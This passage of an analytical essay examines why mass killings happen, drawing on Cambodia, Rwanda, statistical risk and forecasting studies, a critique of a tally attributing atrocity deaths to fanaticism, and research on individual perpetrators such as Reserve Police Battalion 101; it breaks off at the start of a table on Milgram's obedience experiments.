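The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. Estimates of the death toll range from about 750,000 to more than 3 million, in a population of roughly 8 million. Demographers working for the later war crimes tribunal estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, about 800,000 of them violent.

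Belief in a threat explains many of the violent deaths in Cambodia. Pol Pot warned in 1976 of hidden "microbes" inside the party, and his security police looked for agents of the CIA, the Soviet KGB and Vietnam. At the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured people until they confessed to working for one of these, or sometimes all three. At least 12,000 people were held at S-21, and only a handful survived. Cadres had a saying that to remove the weeds one must also dig up the roots, and the guards killed prisoners' wives and children too.

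Most of the other deaths came from hunger, exhaustion and disease. The Khmer Rouge emptied the cities, put almost everyone to work in the fields and demanded impossible rice harvests. They took rice for the army and for export while the people who grew it starved. These deaths were largely incidental to the leaders' attempt at a very rapid agrarian revolution. But when the harvests failed, the leaders blamed saboteurs and took the failure as further evidence of a conspiracy.

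Vietnam was a real adversary, in large part because the Khmer Rouge provoked it. In 1977 and 1978 their troops crossed the border and massacred Vietnamese villagers. In May 1978 the state radio urged each Cambodian to kill thirty Vietnamese, claiming that at that rate two million Cambodians would be enough to destroy Vietnam. That same month Pol Pot turned on the people of Cambodia's Eastern Zone, next to the border, whom he accused of having Vietnamese minds. His forces killed at least 100,000 people there.

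The purge turned loyal local commanders into the enemies it was meant to destroy. They fled to Vietnam, which invaded in December and installed one of them, Heng Samrin, as head of state. Leader Maynard uses Cambodia as an example of mass killing that proved disastrous for its perpetrators by provoking other states. Cambodia's leaders had a milder precedent in Vietnam, whose communist government sent hundreds of thousands of defeated opponents to re-education camps after winning its own war in 1975. Many died there, but the government did not set out to kill them all.

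### Rwanda in 1994

Rwanda's leaders faced a more immediate danger. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. In 1993 Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi murdered that country's first elected Hutu president. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Hutu hardliners took power and organised the killing of Tutsi throughout the country. The killing lasted about a hundred days. Estimates of the dead range from about 500,000 to just over a million, most of them Tutsi.

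The hardliners claimed that Tutsi civilians were accomplices of the RPF and wanted to restore the old Tutsi monarchy. Some young Tutsi had left to join the RPF. But the killers also murdered babies, hospital patients and families sheltering in churches, as well as Hutu politicians who supported a peace agreement.

Many of the hardliners' listeners would have found their reason for killing children plausible. Hundreds of thousands of Tutsi had fled earlier massacres, beginning in 1959, and some who fled as children came back thirty years later as RPF soldiers. In 1992 Léon Mugesera, a ruling-party politician, told a crowd that letting the Tutsi escape in 1959 had been a mistake. His reasoning was much like that of the invented ruler who feared that any survivors would return. However, the refugees returned by force because successive governments had driven them out and refused to let them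 return peacefully.

The peace agreement of August 1993 also offered a less violent option, at least in principle. The RPF would have joined the government and supplied 40 per cent of the army's soldiers and half its officers. Hutu leaders could reasonably doubt that they would be safe afterwards, but the hardliners would certainly have lost power, which gave them a motive for encouraging fear whether or not they shared it. During the genocide, soldiers and militiamen spent weeks killing civilians while the RPF advanced, and by July the RPF had won the war. The hardliners might well have lost even without the genocide, so we can infer little about their motives from their defeat.

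### Similar fears without extermination

During the First World War, other empires also suspected their minorities of helping the enemy. The Russian army expelled at least half a million Jews from areas near the front, and the government deported about 200,000 ethnic Germans. Austria-Hungary interned tens of thousands of Serbs and Ruthenians and executed thousands as supposed spies. Many people died, but neither empire tried to destroy a whole people. Wartime suspicion alone therefore does not explain what happened to the Armenians. The comparison is imperfect, because the Ottomans had just lost nearly all their European territory and had more reason to fear that their state would disappear.

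Comparing how the same leaders treated different groups, or the same group at different times, removes some of this difficulty.

| Regime | Suspected group | Milder treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | Greeks, from November 1914 | Stopped mass expulsions and moved some coastal communities inland |
| Soviet Union | Koreans in the Far East, 1937 | Deported about 172,000 people to Central Asia |
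| Khmer Rouge | Ethnic Vietnamese, 1975 | Expelled about 150,000 people to Vietnam |
| Rwanda | Alleged RPF accomplices, 1990 | Arrested around 10,000 people and released most within months |

These leaders could all conceive of responses short of extermination, though those responses were still brutal. Ottoman forces massacred Greeks in some places, many Koreans died during deportation, and Rwandan officials organised local killings of Tutsi between 1990 and 1993. The Ottomans had a practical reason to hold back, since Greece was still neutral and might have joined their enemies. Stalin seems to have thought that Koreans would be harmless once they were far from Japan. But when the border conflict with Vietnam grew worse, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly all the ethnic Vietnamese who had stayed behind. The leaders' beliefs about the danger, and about what they would suffer for their response,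 made a large difference.

In *Making and Unmaking Nations*, the political scientist Scott Straus made a more systematic comparison of Rwanda and the Darfur region of Sudan, where governments committed genocide, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where rebellions or political crises could have led to genocide but did not. According to a review by Staniland (2016), Straus started from the observation that existing theories predict far more genocides than happen, partly because scholars rarely study crises that ended without one.

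Straus, in *Killing Campaigns*, reports that leaders were more willing to use mass violence when they perceived a greater threat in war. Their response also depended on the country's "founding narrative", the story its leaders told about whom the state was for. Rwanda's leaders after independence described the state as belonging to the Hutu majority, so they could easily present a Tutsi rebellion as an attack on the nation by all Tutsi. Côte d'Ivoire's first president had instead praised dialogue and welcomed immigrants. When rebels seized the northern half of the country in 2002, some politicians and militias attacked northerners and foreigners, but the government did not try to exterminate them. Straus also found that some economies give leaders a reason for restraint. Côte d'Ivoire's, for example, depended on cocoa farms where northerners and immigrants did much of the work.

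Turner (2018), in a review of *Making and Unmaking Nations*, praises the use of these negative cases but objects that Straus seems to take what elites told him at face value. Leaders who avoided a genocide may well credit their nation's tolerant values afterwards. There are also only five cases, and the rebels in Senegal and Mali never threatened the capital as the RPF did. Côte d'Ivoire is the most useful comparison because its government lost control of half the country. It suggests even a serious military threat need not lead to genocide if leaders do not see a whole ethnic group as the enemy.

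### How a false belief resists correction

Killing from a false belief in a threat falls between killing for gain and killing for its own sake. It is instrumental in form, because the killers want safety and would stop if they felt safe. But the facts about the victims have little effect on whether the killers feel safe.

One reason is that persecution can produce false evidence that seems to justify it. In June 1937 the NKVD told its chief in Western Siberia, Sergei Mironov, to investigate an underground network of rebels. He supplied fabricated material, which Ezhov passed on to Stalin, according to Khlevniuk. Torture then produced the names of more supposed conspirators. Victory in the Second World War also seemed to vindicate the terror, though the terror had greatly weakened the country, as Harris notes in The Conversation's *What Stalin's Great Terror can tell us about Russia today*.

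Killing can also create the threat that the killers fear. Talaat told Morgenthau that the Turks had to finish with the Armenians because the survivors would plan their revenge. Himmler gave the same reason for killing Jewish children. In Cambodia, the purges did drive former allies to join the enemy. No evidence can refute a claim about what someone might do one day, so Armenians could not clear themselves by proving that they had done nothing.

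Even so, whether a ruler acts on this belief also depends on how much he values innocent lives. Stalin said in June 1937 that it would be a good result if 5 per cent of the people arrested turned out to be real enemies, Leader Maynard notes. Suppose that one suspect in twenty is an enemy agent who will do 100 units of damage. A ruler who kills all twenty prevents that damage but also kills nineteen innocent people. If he values each innocent life at 6 units, the loss is 114 and he will refuse. Another ruler with the same belief about the threat who values each at 4 will go ahead, because the loss is only 76. A ruler who places no value on these lives will kill on the faintest suspicion, unless the killing has other drawbacks.

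The distinction between means and ends therefore still describes what killers want, but it predicts poorly what they will do unless we also know how accurate their beliefs are and how much they value the victims' lives.

A frightened ruler may also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with his victims. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938 and later had Ezhov shot. Perhaps he thought he had destroyed the fifth column, or perhaps he had finally noticed the damage. Hitler had annexed Austria and the Sudetenland that year, so war was by then closer than when the killing began.

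## Statistical studies of when mass killing begins and which motives drove the deaths

Most case studies begin with a mass killing and work back to its causes. Statistical studies also include wars, coups and quiet years in which no mass killing happened, so they can measure what raises the risk. Other studies examine how many people die once the killing has started, and a recent essay tries to divide the deaths since 1800 by motive.

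### What raises the risk

In one of the most influential of these studies, published in 2003, the political scientist Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars, revolutions and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five of them led to genocide or to "politicide", her word for the mass murder of political opponents. Every country in her sample was already in crisis, so she was asking why some crises lead to mass killing and others don't. The risk was about two and a half times as high if the ruling elite had an exclusionary ideology, three and a half times as high under autocracies, and more than three times as high in countries with an earlier genocide. Her model classified about three-quarters of the crises correctly, but she tested it on the same crises she had used to build it, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

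*The Strategic Versus the Neo-Ideological Model* (Palcu-Johnston, 2023) quotes Harff's definition of an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with some overriding purpose that "justifies efforts to restrict, persecute, or eliminate certain categories of people". The label covers East Germany, Bhutan, and Taiwan in the 1980s as well as Iraq and Serbia. It identifies governments willing to exclude people, most of which did not try to exterminate anyone.

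A year after Harff, Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000, using Valentino's threshold of 50,000 civilian deaths within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, especially when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the government. This fits Valentino's account of armies that kill villagers to weaken guerrillas. But massacres can also drive villagers to join the guerrillas, as they did in Guatemala, so some of the support may have resulted from the killing.

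The economists Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner modelled a different motive in *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015). In their model, a group in power has to share the country's income with a rival group, whose share depends on its size. The rulers can increase their own share by killing some of their rivals, but they lose the income they earned from the victims' labour.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Twenty families, ten of them in the ruling group, divide an oil income of 200 equally, so the ruling group gets 100. It also taxes each of the other ten families 4, for a total of 140. If it kills five of those families, its share of the oil rises to 133 and its tax revenue falls to 20, for a total of 153. If the tax were 8 per family, the killing would reduce the ruling group's income from 180 to 173. If the rulers could keep all the oil without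 killing anyone, killing would only reduce their tax revenue.

The model therefore predicts more mass killing where natural resources are valuable, labour is unproductive and rulers can't avoid sharing. Esteban and his colleagues found support for this in data on countries and on ethnic groups from the second half of the twentieth century. In the example, though, expelling five families would bring the same gain as killing them, so the model explains why rulers might want fewer people to share with but not why they would choose killing.

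### A direct test of threat against ideology

Palcu-Johnston compared the effects of threats and ideology in a single dataset covering 158 countries from 1955 to 2011. The thesis defines a mass killing as one in which organised forces set out to eliminate a political, ethnic or religious group and kill at least 1,000 of its civilians. A new mass killing began in about 0.6 per cent of country-years. A civil war in the previous year roughly tripled the odds of a new mass killing, and an assassination or attempted assassination of a politician multiplied them by 2.7. An exclusionary ideology, as measured by an updated version of Harff's indicator, doubled them.

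Ideology and threats both mattered, but Palcu-Johnston wanted to test the more specific idea that ideology would have its greatest effect when leaders were under threat, because they would use it to decide whom to blame. This is close to Leader Maynard's theory. The data did not confirm the idea, since none of the interactions between ideology and threats was statistically significant. Palcu-Johnston concluded that exclusionary beliefs do not significantly influence how leaders interpret threats.

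That conclusion is too strong. The estimate for civil war is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that ranges from exclusionary ideology reducing the effect of a civil war by almost three-quarters to tripling it. The data include only about sixty new mass killings, too few to settle the matter. Besides, a factor that doubles the odds everywhere adds more risk where the risk is already high. In one set of the thesis's estimates, ideology raises the probability of mass killing from 1 to 3 per cent in countries without a civil war, and from 5 to 9 per cent in countries with one.

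According to Palcu-Johnston, Hong and Kim found in 2019 that exclusionary beliefs and territorial threats raised the risk of mass killing only when both were present.

The thesis's findings on guerrilla war also differ from those of Valentino and his colleagues. Civil wars between evenly matched armies raised the odds of mass killing 4.6 times, while guerrilla wars raised them only 2.1 times, which just missed statistical significance. One explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, is that each side holds territory in a conventional civil war, so a government can easily identify civilians who support the enemy. In a guerrilla war, the government has a reason not to massacre villagers, because it needs them to tell it where the guerrillas are hiding.

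The two studies may both be right, because they measure different things. Guerrilla wars could produce more of the very large killings that Valentino and his colleagues counted, while conventional civil wars produce more killings of a few thousand people. When Palcu-Johnston compared mass killings with wars in the same year instead of the year before, the odds of mass killing were almost four times as high with guerrilla war, but the same-year comparison makes it hard to tell whether the war led to the killing or the reverse.

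### What makes an atrocity deadlier

In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, the economist Eswaran (2021) examines which factors are associated with a higher death rate once an atrocity happens. The study covers 363 atrocities since 1800, each with at least 1,000 deaths, and mostly sets aside why they began. It includes deliberate famines and the killing of prisoners of war, but leaves out soldiers who died in battle.

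It starts from a model that combines territory with identity. Two groups fight over a piece of land, and each one's chance of winning depends on how much it spends on the fight and how good its technology is. Each group also dislikes seeing the land in the other's hands, which Eswaran calls "spite". If the land is worth 100 and the groups have equal technology and no spite, each will spend 25. If one group instead minds losing the land to its rival as much as it would enjoy having it, that group will spend 44 and its rival 22, and its chance of winning will rise from a half to two-thirds. Eswaran assumes that the harder a group fights, the more civilians die on the other side.

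In the model, a group with no spite that valued the land at 200 would also spend 44, and its rival would again spend 22. So even if the model were exactly right, we couldn't infer from the fighting and the deaths whether the stronger motive was hatred or greed. "Spite" here means wanting the rival not to have the land, rather than wanting people dead, so the spiteful group would be satisfied if its rival went away.

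About 53 per cent of the atrocities accompanied conflicts over territory, but the main regressions leave this variable out, so they don't directly test the territorial motive assumed in the model. In these regressions, the death rate since 1901 was about 2.75 times as high when the killers and victims had different religions. A difference in ethnicity alone had no clear effect. Death rates were higher when the killers' country was richer than the victims', which Eswaran uses as a rough measure of better technology. Each increase of one in the ratio of the killers' income to the victims' went with about 8 per cent more deaths. This suggests that a large advantage in power makes an atrocity deadlier, though it does not show that the advantage causes atrocities.

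Eswaran repeatedly warns that these are correlations, but then uses them to estimate how many Native Americans would have died if Hindus had colonised America. The estimate is about 1.28 million, compared with an assumed 8.5 million killings in the actual colonisation. Only seven of the 363 atrocities were perpetrated by a mainly Hindu country, and none was a conquest of a continent. The estimate assumes that religion would have had the same effect on people with entirely different opportunities and reasons to kill.

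### How well forecasts work

Some researchers use the same kinds of data to predict where mass killing will start next. In 2013 Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues published forecasts for each year from 1988 to 2003, using only information from earlier years. Their model predicted ten of the eleven genocides and politicides that began in that period and correctly classified 79 per cent of the country-years in which none began.

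Mass killing is so rare that even a good model produces mostly false alarms. With about 160 countries over sixteen years, wrongly classifying 21 per cent of the cases in which no mass killing began means roughly 500 false alarms for ten correct warnings. A shorter list would miss more cases, since only six of the eleven mass killings began in the 5 per cent of countries that the model ranked as most at risk.

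The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, regularly ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. In its tests on past data, about two-thirds of the countries that later had a new mass killing had ranked in the top thirty, but most countries in the top thirty did not have one in the forecast period. Governments can use such rankings to decide where to look more closely, but not to conclude that a particular government is about to kill.

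Forecasting models can also work well without including anything that motivates the killers. Infant mortality, for example, is a useful predictor even though it gives governments no motive to massacre civilians, because it tends to be high in poor, badly governed and unstable countries.

### Why a correlation does not identify a motive

A correlation between mass killing and oil or ideology doesn't establish a motive, even though people do kill for both. Oil, for example, can raise the risk in several ways. It makes land more valuable, which gives rulers a reason to remove the people living there. It also attracts rebels, which gives rulers something to fear, and pays for soldiers, which lets rulers attack a group they already hated.

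Suppose 100 countries have oil and 100 do not, and ten leaders in each group want to exterminate a minority purely out of hatred. All ten leaders with oil can afford the troops to do it, but only two of those without oil can. Mass killing will then be five times as common in the countries with oil, even though no leader killed anybody for oil.

The same problem affects ideology. In 2018 the political scientist Nam Kyu Kim found that leaders who came to power through revolutions were more likely than others to begin a genocide or politicide. He suggests this is because they are more committed to transforming society, take more risks, have learned that violence works, and command disciplined organisations that can carry it out. Only the first reason concerns what the leaders ultimately want, and even a leader who wants to transform society may see killing as a means of doing so.

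Ideology may also follow from material interests. Settlers who want a people's land have a reason to believe that those people are savages. In that case, the ideology would correlate with killing in the data, but removing it might only lead the settlers to find another excuse.

Better data could rule out some of these explanations. Researchers could test whether killing rises and falls with the world price of a resource when that price changes for reasons unconnected with the country that produces it. If it did, this would be good evidence that material gain affected the killers' decisions. It would not prove that they placed no value on the deaths, because in the invented case of the valley, the ruler who wanted his victims dead also stopped killing when it became too expensive. The statistics are best at showing what makes mass killing more likely, and the records of individual cases are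 better evidence of what the killers would have accepted instead.

### Counting the deaths by motive

Another quantitative approach is to list the worst atrocities and ask what drove each one. David Althaus and colleagues do this in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. They focus on fascist or extreme ethnic nationalism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism.

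They found 116 events since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, and 266 million deaths in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these, or 68 per cent. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the regimes of Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they divide into three entries. Of the other two, they attribute Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between states.

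For a second calculation, they used only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. They assigned 174 million of these deaths (69 per cent) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16 per cent) to non-fanatical ones, leaving about 39 million in neither category. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60 per cent of the deaths, and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

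Because a few events account for most of the deaths, reclassifying one can greatly change the totals by motive. The Taiping Rebellion, from 1850 to 1864, killed more than 20 million people. Its leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, and his followers fought to rid the world of demons. But Qing armies also massacred people and devastated the countryside, mainly to keep the dynasty in power. If we classify deaths by the motives of whoever caused them, many of the rebellion's deaths count as non-fanatical.

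Japan's war in Asia is another doubtful case. Japanese leaders believed in their nation's superiority and demanded total devotion to the emperor. They also wanted oil, coal, farmland and protection from the Soviet Union, as many less fanatical empires would have. The table shows what happens if we move 20 million deaths, a deliberately large round number, from each of these wars to the non-fanatical column. It also shows what happens if we add two sets of famines that the essay leaves out, which killed about 30 million people in Mao's Great Leap Forward and about 27 million in British India.

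| Version of the tally | Fanatical | Non-fanatical |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 174 million (69%) | 40 million (16%) |
| Taiping Rebellion moved | 154 million (61%) | 60 million (24%) |
| Taiping Rebellion and Japan's war moved | 134 million (53%) | 80 million (32%) |
| Published version plus famines, with Mao's as fanatical | 204 million (66%) | 67 million (22%) |
| Published version plus famines, with both as non-fanatical | 174 million (56%) | 97 million (31%) |
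| Both wars moved, both famines added as non-fanatical | 134 million (43%) | 137 million (44%) |

The claim that fanatics were involved in most of the deaths would still hold after moving both wars to the non-fanatical group, or after adding both famines to it. But adding both famines and moving just one of the wars would bring the fanatical share to just under half. So the result does not depend on a single doubtful case, but the precise figure of 69 per cent deserves little weight.

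Treating the Second World War as one event would affect the claim about eight of the ten more than it would affect the deaths. It would merge three fanatical entries into one and bring two smaller events into the list, so the new count would be between six and eight out of ten, depending on how the two added events were classified. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is debatable, and point out that the war, the Taiping Rebellion, Stalin and Mao would still account for most of the deaths in the list.

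### The 1800 cut-off and the missing famines

Starting in 1800 leaves out several huge atrocities with strong material motives. According to the essay, the Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before that date. The Mongol conquests also came earlier. Adding 30 million deaths for the slave trades and 40 million for the Mongols (the middle of the popular estimates), all as non-fanatical, would lower the fanatical share from 69 to 54 per cent. Including earlier religious wars and persecutions would raise it again somewhat.

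It makes sense to prefer recent cases because the records are better and the states and ideologies involved are more like today's. But the cut-off means the tally mainly describes the period in which communism and fascism arose, so it is weak evidence that fanaticism has always been the main cause of mass killing.

One reader objected that the Mongols simply wanted an empire, and that the great danger in history was an imbalance of power, whatever the stronger side believed. Althaus and colleagues replied that an overwhelming advantage can also prevent war, because the weaker side submits or quickly loses. They gave the United States after the Cold War as an example, and argued that the values of whoever holds power matter most.

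This reply works better for wars between states than for mass killing, which usually happens within them. In Eswaran's data, 63 per cent of the atrocities were domestic. American dominance did not protect Rwanda's Tutsi in 1994 from an army and militias much stronger than they were. A power imbalance gives the stronger side the opportunity to kill, and that side's values affect whether it does. The tally can't separate the effects of opportunity and values, because almost every large killing of civilians involves a great imbalance of power.

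The essay leaves out deaths it classifies as accidental, such as those in the Great Leap Forward and the Indian famines. It includes the Soviet famine in Ukraine because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It also counts deaths from hunger and disease in the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (a Muslim uprising in nineteenth-century China) and the Congo, because the records are too poor to separate them from killings. It estimates that violence directly caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese rebellions.

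Althaus defends the exclusion by arguing that accidental deaths don't reveal what people ultimately want. He asks why a count that included famines should leave out epidemics, cancer and old age. He also says that adding the famines wouldn't change the results much, and the table supports him if we attribute Mao's famine to fanatics.

The comparison with cancer is less convincing. Government policy did not cause most cancers, but Mao's officials took grain from starving villages, and Britain kept exporting grain from India during some famines there. These deaths are evidence that the people in charge were willing to let others die for the sake of their plans or principles. A study of hostility can reasonably leave them out, but a study of how often powerful people kill through indifference would lose most of its evidence without them.

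### From fanaticism to killing as an end

Another critic told Althaus that the method was circular, because he had selected intentional killings and then found that fanatics were responsible for them. Althaus answered that people can also kill intentionally for strategy, resources or personal glory, and that two of the ten worst atrocities were not fanatical. This answers the objection as stated, but the definition of fanaticism creates a related problem. It includes willingness to use extreme violence, a trait that anyone who carries out a mass killing has. The classification therefore depends on the other two traits, certainty and hatred of an enemy group, which are easy to infer from the killing itself.

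The label of fanaticism can also be broadened to cover difficult cases. A critic from Indonesia pointed to the massacres of 1965–66, when the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million alleged communists with encouragement from the United States. She argued that people who saw themselves as defenders of freedom and reason could support mass killing too. Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven the violence and that the killings violated liberal principles. He may be right about the massacres, but if supporters of any cause count as fanatics once they support enough killing, almost every case in the tally will be attributed to fanaticism.

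A more basic difficulty is that one event can have several major drivers. The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver if it is among the handful of most important causes. It also says that competition for power played a part in essentially all atrocities. A list of atrocities in which the pursuit of power was a major driver might well include all ten. That list would be no less accurate, and it would seem to show that mass killing is nearly always instrumental. Counting the events in which a motive was present doesn't tell us how much of the killing would have happened without it.

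Althaus and colleagues say they focus on intentional deaths because these are "most revealing of terminal preferences", meaning what people value for its own sake. But people can also kill intentionally as a means to an end. A terror bomber intends to kill civilians but may want only to end the war. Fanatics may also kill as a means to an end. Stalin's officials were certain of their doctrine and merciless to their enemies, but the best explanation of the Great Terror is that Stalin feared a fifth column. The Cultural Revolution, which Althaus and colleagues consider one of the clearest cases of fanaticism, probably killed between 1.1 million and 1.6 million people. Most were killed by authorities restoring control rather than by the Red Guards who had rebelled in Mao's name.

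The tally also includes soldiers, and armies usually kill enemy soldiers to win. Most of the people killed directly in the First World War were soldiers. Many millions of people in the Second World War were also killed for the sake of winning, even where the army that killed them served a fanatical government.

The murder of about 6 million Jews, just over 2 per cent of the 253 million deaths in the tally, is one of the strongest candidates for killing as an end in itself. Other victims belong in the same category, but nobody has counted them, and the records would often be too poor to do so. The 174 million are people who died in events that fanatics helped to cause, and many of those fanatics wanted land, food, safety or power. The officials who drew up the Hunger Plan, for example, served a fanatical regime but mainly wanted grain.

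Althaus thinks his critics focus too much on the table. He says he would worry about fanaticism even if it had caused only a few atrocities, because fanatics are unusually unwilling to compromise. That argument depends on how often fanatics refuse a deal, and they have sometimes made one. The Nazi government spared some Jews in exchange for foreign currency, and Stalin made a pact with Hitler in 1939.

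## Interviews and experiments: why individuals take part

Many of the people who carry out a mass killing are not fanatics, even when the leaders who ordered it are. Interviews and court testimony are the best evidence of why these people take part, but poor evidence of why leaders began the killing.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Historians know an unusual amount about one German unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, because West German investigators interrogated 210 of its roughly 500 former members. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses their testimony to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre. The men were 39 years old on average. Most were working-class and came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany, and about a quarter of the men belonged to the Nazi Party.

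On 13 July 1942 the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 arrived at the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He had tears in his eyes as he told his men, and he offered to excuse any of the older ones who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others stepped forward too. During the day more men asked to stop, hid among the trucks or deliberately missed, but most kept shooting until dusk.

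In *Ordinary Men*, an extract from his 1992 book, Browning (2024) estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the battalion became killers. By November 1943 its members had shot more than 38,000 Jews and deported another 45,000, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

Fear of punishment doesn't explain well why the men took part. Trapp protected those who refused, and a lieutenant who openly objected to the killing was later promoted. In hundreds of post-war trials, no defendant could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

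Browning gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre, so anyone who refused left the killing to his comrades and risked becoming an outcast among the only people he knew in a hostile country. Most of those who refused said that they were too weak, not that the killing was wrong. Careers mattered too. Two men who refused explained that they had businesses at home and didn't need to get ahead in the police. Browning argues that years of propaganda had made it easier for these men to go along with the killing but had not prepared them to do it.

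Policemen who killed to keep their comrades' respect had an instrumental motive, but the regime did not share it. The regime wanted the Jews of Józefów dead, and it used the battalion partly because the railway to the Sobibor death camp was out of service. If we knew only that the policemen wanted respect and promotion, we might misunderstand why the regime ordered the killing.

### Goldhagen's reading of the same testimony

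Goldhagen studied the same battalion but argues in *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier 1996) that the men killed willingly because they shared Hitler's view of the Jews. One policeman recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Other policemen ordered copies of photographs of the killings.

His strongest evidence comes from a different group, the guards on a death march from the Helmbrechts camp near the end of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants ordered them to stop killing Jews. Over three weeks the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 other prisoners. Obedience cannot explain these killings, which are hard to explain without hatred of Jews.

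Browning replies that people without a German upbringing behaved in much the same way. Fourteen Luxembourgers served in the battalion, and a German witness remembered them at every action. The evidence is thin because it rests on one witness, and two of the Luxembourgers who later wrote about their service did not mention Jews. Browning also cites Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked as an interpreter at a German police station in Mir, in Belarus. Rufeisen, who had no reason to make excuses for the Germans there, said that three of the thirteen never joined in killing Jews. Some of the others were enthusiastic, but he thought the men generally regarded the killing as dirty work.

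The two scholars also disagree about which testimony to trust. Goldhagen rejects any self-excusing statement that other evidence does not confirm. Browning objects that this removes most of the evidence of reluctance, so Goldhagen was bound to find little of it. But the policemen had a strong reason to hide hatred. Under West German law, killing out of racial hatred was murder, while a man who had only followed orders might be punished less severely. The policemen said almost nothing about antisemitism, and Browning accepts that we cannot tell what their silence means.

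Browning's mixture of motives fits the battalion better than a single motive, because it can account for the men who refused, those who broke down and those who volunteered. He may underestimate how many of the men hated Jews. Even if Goldhagen were right, the killing would not necessarily have been an end in itself. One policeman Goldhagen quotes had believed that Jews caused Germany's decline after the First World War. Someone who believes that may kill for revenge or to prevent further harm.

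A person's conduct can also be misleading about his beliefs. Goldhagen (2009), in *Understanding Genocides*, describes Martin Mundschütz, a committed Nazi who approved of the extermination but broke down after taking part in it and begged for a transfer. His SS commander sent him home. By contrast, many of Trapp's men kept killing even though it horrified them.

### Interviews in Rwandan prisons

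In 2002 Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. He chose prisoners who had pleaded guilty, since they had less reason to deny what they had done. They were much like other Hutu men in age, education and occupation. Most said they took part because other Hutu pressed or threatened them, or because the war and the president's assassination had made them afraid or angry. Few described a long-standing hatred of Tutsi, and many had been on good terms with Tutsi neighbours. Some mentioned looting, which is much more prominent in the journalist Jean Hatzfeld's interviews with a group of killers from one district.

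Prisoners have a reason to say that someone forced them to kill. Straus also could not interview perpetrators who had died or fled, and he met few of the genocide's organisers. These gaps matter because he thinks that soldiers and militiamen, a small minority of the perpetrators, did most of the killing. Suppose that 90 men kill one person each under pressure, and ten men kill ten each out of hatred. Hatred then accounts for more than half of the deaths, though it motivated only a tenth of the killers.

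### Radio reception as a natural experiment

Researchers can also study motives by looking for something that changed people's behaviour. RTLM, a radio station founded by Hutu hardliners, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and described it as self-defence. Rwanda's hills blocked its signal in some places but not in others nearby, more or less at random. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared reception in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. About 77,000 people were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for other violence.

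A large increase in reception (one standard deviation) raised participation by 12 to 13 per cent. He estimates that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total. It added about 6,000 militia perpetrators in villages that could receive it and another 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages. Reception of another station, which did not broadcast such propaganda, had no effect.

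The 10 per cent figure is probably more reliable than the 51,000. Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the killing. That is less than half the number prosecuted, so some of those prosecuted may have done little or nothing.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, makes the more serious objection that being able to receive the broadcasts doesn't show that people listened to them. In the median village, only a tenth of the area could receive the signal, and there is no direct measure of who tuned in. He also found that including reception did not help the model predict violence in places left out of the calculation. This second result is weaker evidence against an effect, because a real effect of this size might barely improve predictions. But without evidence about listening, we cannot be sure how the broadcasts would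 have produced the violence.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not identify a motive. The broadcasts spread fear and hatred, but they also told listeners that the government wanted Tutsi dead and would not punish people for killing them or taking their property. Greedy and frightened listeners could respond in the same way. Straus thinks the radio mainly encouraged a few important local figures and mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that the estimate cannot disprove this. We would expect such large indirect effects if local leaders heard the broadcasts and then recruited others.

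A later study supports the view that recruiters mattered. Rain on dirt tracks made some villages harder for armed groups to reach. The economist Thorsten Rogall used this difference and found in 2021 that each additional soldier or militiaman brought in about seven civilian perpetrators.

### Obedience, or belief in a cause

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks in what they thought was a study of learning. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied the situation to see when people would refuse. The table uses the results Browning reports.

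| Situation | Share who continued to the strongest shock |
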